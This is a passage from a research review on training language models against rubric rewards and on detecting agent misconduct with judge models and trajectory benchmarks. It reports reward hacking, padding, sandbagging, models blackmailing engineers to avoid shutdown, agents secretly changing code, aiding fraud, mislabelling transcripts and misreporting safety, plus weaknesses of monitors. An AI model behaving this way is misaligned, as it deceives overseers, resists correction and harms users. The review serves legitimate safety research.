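Training against a rubric can produce work that people prefer overall but make it worse on a quality that the training judge assesses badly. The best evidence from human raters comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. They asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and thought they would lead to better results. But the experts rated these plans better on feasibility, which includes avoiding unnecessary steps, in only 36% of comparisons.

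Goel and colleagues took two precautions that the experiments above lacked. They penalised any plan over 750 words, and they used the model from step 100 because a stronger judge's scores stopped following the training judge's after about step 120. Their study also gives evidence against treating any panel of models' judgments as the truth, since a jury of three frontier models agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.30.

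The exploitation rate depends on the panel's criterion scores, which have a similar weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. Their measure averages accuracy over met and unmet criteria, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel was no more accurate than the judge it was checking. An exploitation rate of 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore mostly reflect disagreement between equally good judges.

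Frontier models may also be stricter than doctors. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared judge models with physicians on 6,853 criteria and found that GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that GPT-5 and other judges agreed with physicians less on positive criteria than on negative ones, probably because physicians gave credit for positive ones more readily than the judges did. Positive criteria dominate the rubrics here, so if the panel is similarly strict, the exploitation rates are too high in all four runs.

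Strictness does not easily explain the *rise* from 39% to 65%. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a constant bias in a judge would move the whole curve up or down without making one judge's score fall while the other's climbs. A bias that grows as the answers change could do that, and only human labels on answers from late in training could rule it out. However, the human labels also suggest that the weak judge is less reliable than the panel, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less well than any panel member did.

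### A warning sign from the policy itself

A developer who already uses the best available judge has no stronger panel to check it with. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure for this situation, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. It takes three steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate how probable each word fragment of that answer is under the policy, first with the rubric in view and then with only the question. Take the average logarithm of these probabilities in each case.
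3. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to answer as though it had read the rubric, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the gap widens again while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably learning something other than how to meet the rubric's criteria.

The measure works because the policy writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. By the panel's scores, even the untrained model met 75% of the medical criteria when it could read them. This was twice as many as any version trained on the weak judge's rewards met without seeing them. The share met with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the policy's rubric-guided answers were a stable reference for comparison.

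In the runs with the weak judge, the training reward was highest at the final checkpoint, but the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, near the point where the panel's score peaked. For the 7-billion and 14-billion models, both happened at the same step. For the 32-billion model, the gap was closest to zero at step 325 and the panel's score peaked at step 400. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak, whereas choosing the final checkpoint left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The difference is small because the panel's scores fell only a little after their peak in these runs, but it would matter more in a collapse like the one in *Rubric Dropout*.

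The gap cannot reveal missing criteria because it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model. A developer therefore needs another way to check qualities the rubric omits, such as having people read a sample of answers without using the rubric.

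### From short answers to agents

The experiments that separate judge errors from missing criteria are narrow. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much training varies by chance. They tested the larger models only with the weak judge. The evidence on missing criteria comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, the same one Ryu and colleagues used. A larger model might pad its answers less, or pad them more convincingly.

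Judge error, at least, also affects training beyond small open models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training Claude Haiku 4.5 against a weaker judge's scores at first raised the scores it received from a stronger model standing in for a human expert, but within a few hundred steps further training had begun to lower them.

Judge errors could be a smaller or larger problem for agents than for these models. An agent's judge can sometimes check a claim directly. If it counts the records in the new database with a query, it can't give credit for material that is merely on a related topic. But the answers here were at most 2,000 tokens long, and the judge saw each one in full. In a 300-step log, a judge can more easily mistake partial evidence for proof, and the policy has many more places to put material that a lenient judge will accept.

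## Training against scored criteria: how the scores are combined, and attempted remedies

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in their models' answers to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes a similar decline to the weighted sum, which lets a policy miss the most important decision and make up the lost reward with easy additions. The paper tests this by changing how the reward combines the criteria while keeping their wording fixed.

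### Higher coverage and worse medical answers

They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum of a judge model's marks as the reward. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the model's answers to HealthBench questions on two measures. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. The doctors' criteria were not used in training.

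Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a second set of runs with the smaller model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so stopping halfway would not have prevented the drop.

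One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two of the doctors' criteria apply. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the advice in text. The second requires it either to ask for the facts needed to tell whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely case. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both. A model trained with the researchers' own method met both in 5,277 characters. At nearly 900 words, its answer was still long for a worried parent.

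Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek chose them in 66% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. DeepSeek is a reasonable stand-in for doctors on these criteria, since it agreed with their labels almost as well as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was weaker on criteria about how complex an answer should be, scoring 0.45 against the average doctor's 0.57.

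### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then trained the model again under other conditions, three times each.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, mild penalty for drift | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
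| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. At 6,800 characters, they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result doesn't rule out harm from length. But length alone cannot explain the differences between the methods, because the model trained on regrouped criteria wrote longer answers (10,400 characters) and scored almost 8 points higher.

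The new weights tripled the value of criteria tagged as critical and set the value of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. This didn't help either, which weakens the simplest version of the researchers' argument. If the policy neglected critical criteria because easy ones added as much to the score, tripling the weight of the critical ones should have made some difference. Perhaps the policy could also satisfy the critical criteria by mentioning the right thing somewhere in a long answer.

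The drift penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word choices move away from the original model's. The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. This slightly overstates the problem, since with the strong penalty the policy kept about a third of the gain in coverage and lost only 5 points of appropriateness.

They also checked the result with other judges. GPT-5.6 Luna comes from another company, while Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge used in training. The table shows appropriateness according to each judge.

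| Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |

All three judges gave the model trained on summed scores the lowest rating. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss by DeepSeek's scores and half by Doubao-lite's. Giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40% by DeepSeek's scores and almost all of it by Doubao-lite's. Because these two judges differed on how much was recovered, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

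These comparisons changed only the judge that evaluated the finished models. Every training run used the same judge, so the comparisons can't show whether training with a better one would have prevented the decline, as it partly did for Mahmoud and colleagues. There are signs that it would have helped. The share of the doctors' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% on the untrained model's answers to about 45% on the trained model's. The policy seems to have learned to write answers that this family of judges accepts too easily.

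In another control, the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and HealthBench coverage was about the same as with the researchers' own method. Choosing the best of six answers evidently does much less harm than 300 steps of optimising against the rubric score. However, after imitation training, the smaller model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and the larger one lost 12 on a test of graduate-level science.

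### All-or-nothing groups with failure clauses

The proposed method, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. The judge gives each group a single all-or-nothing verdict, and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that misses a 10-point criterion in the emergency group loses 4% of the reward under the original sum and 25% under ProRubric.

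Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that voids the group regardless of what else the answer contains. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In the database task, a clause could void "task done" if the agent switched off a validation check at any point.

Before any training, the researchers tested these incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale.

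| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping the criteria removed the reward for names, and ProRubric penalized the needless test. Neither did much to protect the most important advice, even though the argument against summing the scores is that it lets a policy leave that advice out. This may be because an answer that already fails a group loses no further score by leaving out advice in that group.

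ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, it averaged 46.9, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. But it did no better on appropriateness than much simpler changes. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, and giving partial credit for each group made almost no difference.

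Putting all the criteria into one group gave 36.9, with lower coverage. In about two thirds of cases, all eight attempts at a question received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. The theory of all-or-nothing rewards predicts this weakness. The evidence was weaker for another prediction, that grouping would specially favour completing groups only one criterion short, because policies trained on the plain sum favoured those groups too.

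None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score did as well as the groups. This is evidence against Wang and Huang's claim that a holistic score is the worst option for training, at least when the judge is given the criteria.

ProRubric still left both models well below their starting scores. The smaller model fell from 54.1 to 36.8 and the larger from 62.5 to 45.8. The group scores are added together, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers averaged 9,800 characters. When judging without a rubric, Luna chose the untrained model's medical answers over ProRubric's in 80% of decided comparisons, and DeepSeek did so in 33%. Adding a moderate drift penalty to ProRubric gave a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and answers of 4,900 characters.

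### Where the decline did not appear

The same experiment had mixed results in other subjects. DeepSeek scored 200 answers per subject on four general requirements: addressing the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating what is known from what is uncertain. The last two columns show how often judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum.

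| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek prefers untrained | Luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

Writing was the only area where performance on the four requirements did not decline, and both judges preferred the trained model there almost every time. In dialogue, they tended to prefer the trained model despite its lower score. They disagreed completely about science, where training made the answers more complete but much more repetitive. Even the science answers DeepSeek preferred almost never met its own requirement about repetition. Whether training on summed scores made the science answers worse therefore depends on how much a reader values brevity.

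The researchers explain part of the pattern by what each rubric rewards. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and lowered it slightly in science, where criteria often require a derivation. Answers in medicine, where points were easiest to gain, declined most. But the explanation doesn't fit writing, where answers improved even though adding unrequested material raised the reward as much as it did in dialogue. The researchers leave the reason open. One possibility is that people who request a story or an essay want the extra material, unlike a parent asking about a feverish baby.

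Changing only how the scores were combined also helped little in science. With the original wording, grouping the criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while rubrics in the other subjects averaged 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

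### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the medical criteria are partly to blame, although the paper states that they are not. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives appropriateness with and without this criterion.

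| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the missing criterion helped about as much as regrouping the old ones. Together, the two changes recovered 17 or 18 of the 28 points lost, more than either did alone. The training judge's leniency is a good candidate for explaining the remaining 10 or 11.

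Because the scores were combined as a weighted sum, the policy could gain by collecting easy items that the rubric requested. Padding and needless tests did not lower its score because the rubric had no criteria against them. These two explanations overlap in ProRubric, where a failure clause that forbids a needless test both supplies a missing criterion and changes how the scores are combined.

Ryu and colleagues had found that two extra criteria against padding and error hardly helped. The clinical experiment may have had a different result because of how its added criterion was weighted. That criterion carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the total reward.

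The test unfairly favors the added criterion, which requires nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria used to measure the result. The training judge also applied the added criterion crudely, marking it as unmet on 54% of the untrained model's answers, on 82% after the researchers inserted extra rubric terms, and on only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. In practice, the criterion mainly penalized length.

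### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria count at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves or how their scores are summed. It removes a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. All sixteen attempts at the question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

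Random removal makes the reward from each criterion less reliable without changing which criteria add the most reward on average, as the theory showed. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 because it is one point better on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 10 or 0, while the second usually falls between 3 and 7. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that depends on one trick. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

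The table shows scores from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions outside the training data, averaged over late training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model | Medicine: none, 30%, 50% dropped | Science: none, 30%, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

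Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The share of criteria that the weak judge accepted and Claude rejected was 34.7% at the end, compared with 43.4% without dropout. With 60% of criteria dropped, the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to represent a good answer.

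Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 6 and 7 points on science are large enough to take more seriously than the medical ones.

Many rubrics also contain criteria that nearly duplicate each other. In a rubric about a common elbow injury in toddlers, three criteria all concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the method drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, it drops all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, at least one remains and rewards the same phrase. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria in advance and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but in an earlier pair of medical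 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model it scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2.

Dropout hardly changes the best score a model reaches. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. A developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge could stop training near the peak and do at least as well. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is.

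### Repairing rubrics before training

Another approach is to look for ways to game a rubric before a policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a procedure called RubricArmor that alternates attack and repair:

1. A model writes a rubric for a question.
2. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
3. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the fault is real and serious.
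4. A repairing model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without a change. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacking model names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a check for that error.

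Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to include a fault. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one set of questions, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

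They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods, though its advantage was sometimes small. On one test that corrects for answer length, Qwen3-4B won 42.4% of comparisons when trained with RubricArmor, 42.2% with the best rival method, and 40.0% before training.

None of these results directly measures gaming. The pairs of answers didn't come from a policy that had trained on the rubric. RubricArmor's models led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which makes padding a less likely source of their gains. A direct test would count how many of the trained models' full-mark answers contain a serious fault, using the same two checks as the attack step. Even a successful attack phase covers only faults that the attacking model produces and the quality judge detects, and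 a policy may produce others during training.

### Revising criteria during training

A rubric can also change as the policy's mistakes change. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, start from a judge error they call vacuous credit, in which the judge marks a criterion as met although the required content is entirely missing. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it credit.

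They measured how common this is by deleting the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini to 69.8%. When they deleted only generic statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made little difference to either judge.

MetaRubric tries to correct this in two ways. First, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Second, after each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and it rewrites unclear criteria. For instance, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The method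 keeps a rewrite only if the new wording preserves the original requirement and improves the judge's agreement with a panel of reference judgements on separate answers.

On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than plain training with a fixed rubric. A fairer comparison is with other training algorithms that never revise the rubric, and these came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. On HealthBench's harder questions, one of these algorithms scored 13.3 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 13.0 for MetaRubric. Each result comes from a single training run.

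Some of the benefit seems to come from the revisions. When Fan and Yoon froze the wording and the weights, the HealthBench score fell by 3.2 points, and when they removed the evidence checks, it fell by 1.2. But training a new model from the start on the final, revised rubric gave 9.0, less than the 10.6 from plain training on the original. The revisions apparently suit the mistakes a policy makes at a particular stage rather than improving the rubric for every stage. The main comparison reports test scores, not whether vacuous credit became rarer, so it doesn't show that MetaRubric reduces gaming.

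### Agents trained on criteria for each step

The four remedies above come from experiments on written answers. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trained agents on multi-step tasks: household chores in a text-based simulation, shopping in a simulated online store, and searching for answers to questions. The researchers wanted criteria for individual steps because the final result taught the agents very little early in training, when 96.5% of attempts failed. For 85.6% of tasks, every attempt in the group failed, which left no success to learn from. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried useful information, such as a valid move or some progress.

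In TRCA, a language model writes fifteen yes-no rules for each environment before training. During training, a program applies these rules to every step, without a judge model. Five rules detect new relevant information, five detect useful actions and five detect invalid actions. In the shop environment, one rule can reward selecting the colour the customer requested, and another can penalise selecting an unavailable option.

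The reward for each step has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.2, gives credit whenever a step satisfies a positive rule, even if an earlier step already satisfied it, and includes the penalties. The second, with a weight of 0.8, gives credit only the first time a step satisfies a given rule. The agent also receives a reward for completing the task.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the total from the second part has a fixed upper limit, however long the agent continues. The first part has no such limit, so an agent could in principle keep repeating a rewarded step, like the policy in the earlier theoretical example that stays at an intermediate goal. If a rule gives 1 point in total the first time, each repetition gives 0.2, so five repetitions earn another full point. The rules against repeated actions with no effect may prevent some of this repetition. Training with only the limited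 part would remove the incentive to repeat steps, but it lowered success on the household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%, perhaps because it also removed the penalties.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA completed 94.5% of the household tasks and 83.8% of the shopping tasks, compared with 93.3% and 80.3% for the best rival method and 83.3% and 75.0% for a standard method that rewards only the final result. The environments determine success, so an agent can't raise these figures by persuading a judge. Scoring separate aspects of each step therefore improved the result the developers cared about, at least in these environments.

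The success rates don't show whether the agents also learned to collect step rewards without making progress. Measuring that would require tracking repeated rewards during training and checking whether they rise among failed attempts. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents whose criteria need judgement. In the database task, a program can check that all the records have moved or that validation is still on, but it can't easily determine whether the final report is honest. A developer would probably use a judge model for that criterion, and none of the experiments here trained a multi-step agent against one.

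## Detecting misconduct: trajectory benchmarks and audits of frontier models

A program could check whether the trained household and shopping agents had finished their tasks. Programs are much worse at judging whether an agent behaved acceptably along the way, so people and judge models usually do that. Misconduct here means anything the user or developer would not accept if they saw it, such as hiding that a check was switched off. An agent can complete its task and still commit misconduct.

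### Why misconduct is harder to judge than task success

Misconduct is usually rare, so even a good judge raises many false alarms for each real case. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some contain reward hacking, and others contain sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. The best simple judges, which could read the agent's reasoning where it was available, caught 80–90% of the bad runs while falsely flagging 5% of the good ones.

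If one real run in 1,000 contains misconduct, then among 10,000 runs such a judge would find eight or nine of the ten bad ones and wrongly flag about 500 good ones. A reviewer would have to read about 60 flagged runs to find each real case. Failed tasks are far more common than misconduct, so a judge with the same error rate would be right much more often when it flags a run as a failure.

Misconduct can also consist of steps that each look acceptable, like the fifteen small orders that together broke a spending limit. These steps may be far apart. If the database agent copies the customer table to a temporary folder at step 40 and gives a contractor access to that folder at step 210, only the combination leaks the data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* that many steps may separate an agent's act from its cause.

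A rubric may also lack a criterion for what the agent did. Earlier experiments found models blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In later simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found agents secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next. A rubric that covered only blackmail would have missed all four. The mislabelling is a particular problem for automated evaluation, which relies on judge models to label transcripts.

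### A benchmark with delayed triggers

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges recognise and explain unsafe conduct in 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A planning model outlines a scenario from a given type of risk and set of tools, then a language model writes the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. The researchers made safe and unsafe versions from the same outline, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising dangerous topics.

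Some trajectories have a delayed trigger and span two episodes. In the setup episode, ordinary work leaves behind something the agent can use later, such as a permission or an identification number. The danger in the second episode depends only on that earlier material. The agent acts on it in the unsafe version, while in the safe version, with the same history, it refuses, checks first or otherwise removes the danger.

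In one example, a user asks the agent to create a support group, and later to remove a named person from it and unassign all his tickets immediately. The agent does so at once, which affects 14 active tickets. The benchmark labels this unsafe because the agent took a consequential step without confirming it. That label depends on a confirmation rule that was not part of the user's request. Many people would disagree with it, since the agent did exactly what the user asked.

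Judges first decide whether a trajectory is safe or unsafe. For the unsafe ones, they also answer three diagnostic questions:

- **Risk source:** where the danger came from, with eight options, such as a malicious user or a tampered tool.
- **Failure mode:** what the agent did wrong, with 14 options, such as acting without confirmation.
- **Real-world harm:** what kind of damage resulted, with ten options, such as loss of money or privacy.

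The table shows results for five judges, with error rates calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. AgentDoG is a small model trained to diagnose risks in agent trajectories. The last row shows how often three graduate students agreed with the final labels on 50 unsafe trajectories.

| Judge | False passes | False alarms | Verdict accuracy | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
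| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% | 73.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% | 75.5% | 24.8% | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 18% | 76.4% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30% | 37% | 66.8% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| AgentDoG | 11% | 61% | 64.0% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| People | – | – | – | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

Li and colleagues rank judges by F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and this puts GPT-5.4 first. It scored 76.7%, but a judge that flagged every trajectory would score 66%. GPT-5.4 also flagged 40% of the safe trajectories, and a judge with that false-alarm rate would be unusable where misconduct is rare. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary runs, because many of the safe trajectories contain a danger that the agent handled well.

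Judges were much worse at identifying what made a run unsafe than at deciding whether it was unsafe. In one trajectory, an agent checks a car with a tool that should only read the car's state. According to its log, the tool changed the sensitivity of the collision-avoidance system, yet the agent reports that the car appears secure. In cases like this, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the tool as the source of the danger. A company that knows only that the run was unsafe might retrain the agent when it should remove the tool.

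Judges score lower on diagnoses than on verdicts partly because diagnoses have more possible answers. A random guess would be right 50% of the time on a verdict, which has two options, but only 7% of the time on a failure mode, which has 14. Judges also have to learn what the labels mean. After training on 2,000 similar trajectories, a small model's accuracy on risk source rose from 6.6% to 32.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4's. AgentDoG gave the best diagnoses but wrongly flagged most safe runs, so a judge that explains failures well can still be bad at telling whether one occurred.

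The strongest judges detected delayed triggers well. GPT-5.4 caught 96% of these cases, compared with about 85% of all unsafe trajectories in the same analysis. QwQ-32B, a weaker model, caught 10% of the delayed-trigger cases and 18% of all unsafe trajectories. A guard model that flags almost nothing scored 0% on the delayed-trigger set, so the set seems to contain only unsafe runs and not to measure false alarms. Its trajectories average only nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. They test whether a judge can connect two episodes, which is easier than finding one act among 300 steps.

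The benchmark does not compare separate scoring with a holistic verdict. With one prompt, the judge answers only "safe" or "unsafe". With another, used only for trajectories already known to be unsafe, the judge gives all three diagnostic labels in a single answer, so no judge used its diagnosis to reach the verdict.

### The case for judging the whole trajectory

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge should weigh the whole trajectory at once, because warning signs may be few, may come long before the harm, or may become alarming only in combination. A detector that checks one step at a time can miss them, and one that keeps running notes has to select what to record before later steps show what matters.

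Their system, also called TRACE, has two parts. A compressor reads the full trajectory, followed by 16 extra learned tokens, and converts what those tokens pick up into a compact numerical summary. A reader then receives the original trajectory with the summary attached and calculates the probability that the run is unsafe as

p = σ(w · h),

where h is the reader's final internal state, w is a set of learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training uses only the overall safe-or-unsafe labels, so the system has to work out for itself which steps matter.

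The table shows accuracy on three sets of agent records, with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model in each case. MAGE is the method that keeps running notes.

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on labels | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE's advantage is large on one set and small on the other two. On LongSafety, a test of safety in long contexts, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to over 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. But one LongSafety case is mostly ordinary medical guidance with a few late passages about faking a fever, which is quite unlike a log of an agent's actions. MAGE's task is also harder, because it monitors agents while they are still working. TRACE needs the finished record, so it can't stop an agent partway through.

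When Hong and colleagues removed the summary, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop is weaker evidence for compression than its size suggests, because the reader's underlying model stays frozen during training, so without the summary hardly anything in the system has been trained for the task. A model that also read the trajectory directly, but was trained in the ordinary way, scored within about one point of TRACE on the same test.

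The main comparisons are between ways of reaching an overall verdict, so they don't test separate criteria either. The argument for reading the whole trajectory is a reason not to split it by time, but it still allows a judge to assess each criterion separately, as Jang and colleagues did by giving the judge the full run for every criterion. For example, a judge could read all 300 steps and then assess only whether customer data had left the company's control. A practical drawback of TRACE is that people can't tell from its numerical summary which steps led to the verdict.

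### General impressions in misconduct scores

Even when a judge is asked about only one kind of misconduct, the rest of the run can still affect its score. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, 16 judge models scored 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. A model had inserted a failure into each session, and the judges were told which type of failure to look for.

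In one session, the user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests. The agent also ran the full production system, which changed real data in ways that were hard to undo. The reference score for misconduct was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, partly because the fix was correct and the system had run without errors. This looks like a halo effect, in which the quality of the work lowered the misconduct score. Two newer Claude models gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

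Models from the same company often made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.78 for the closest pair of Claude models. By the earlier formula, two such judges provide only as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. Errors in the reference labels would inflate this correlation, but Apollo Research also found that averaging scores from different models worked better than running the same model repeatedly.

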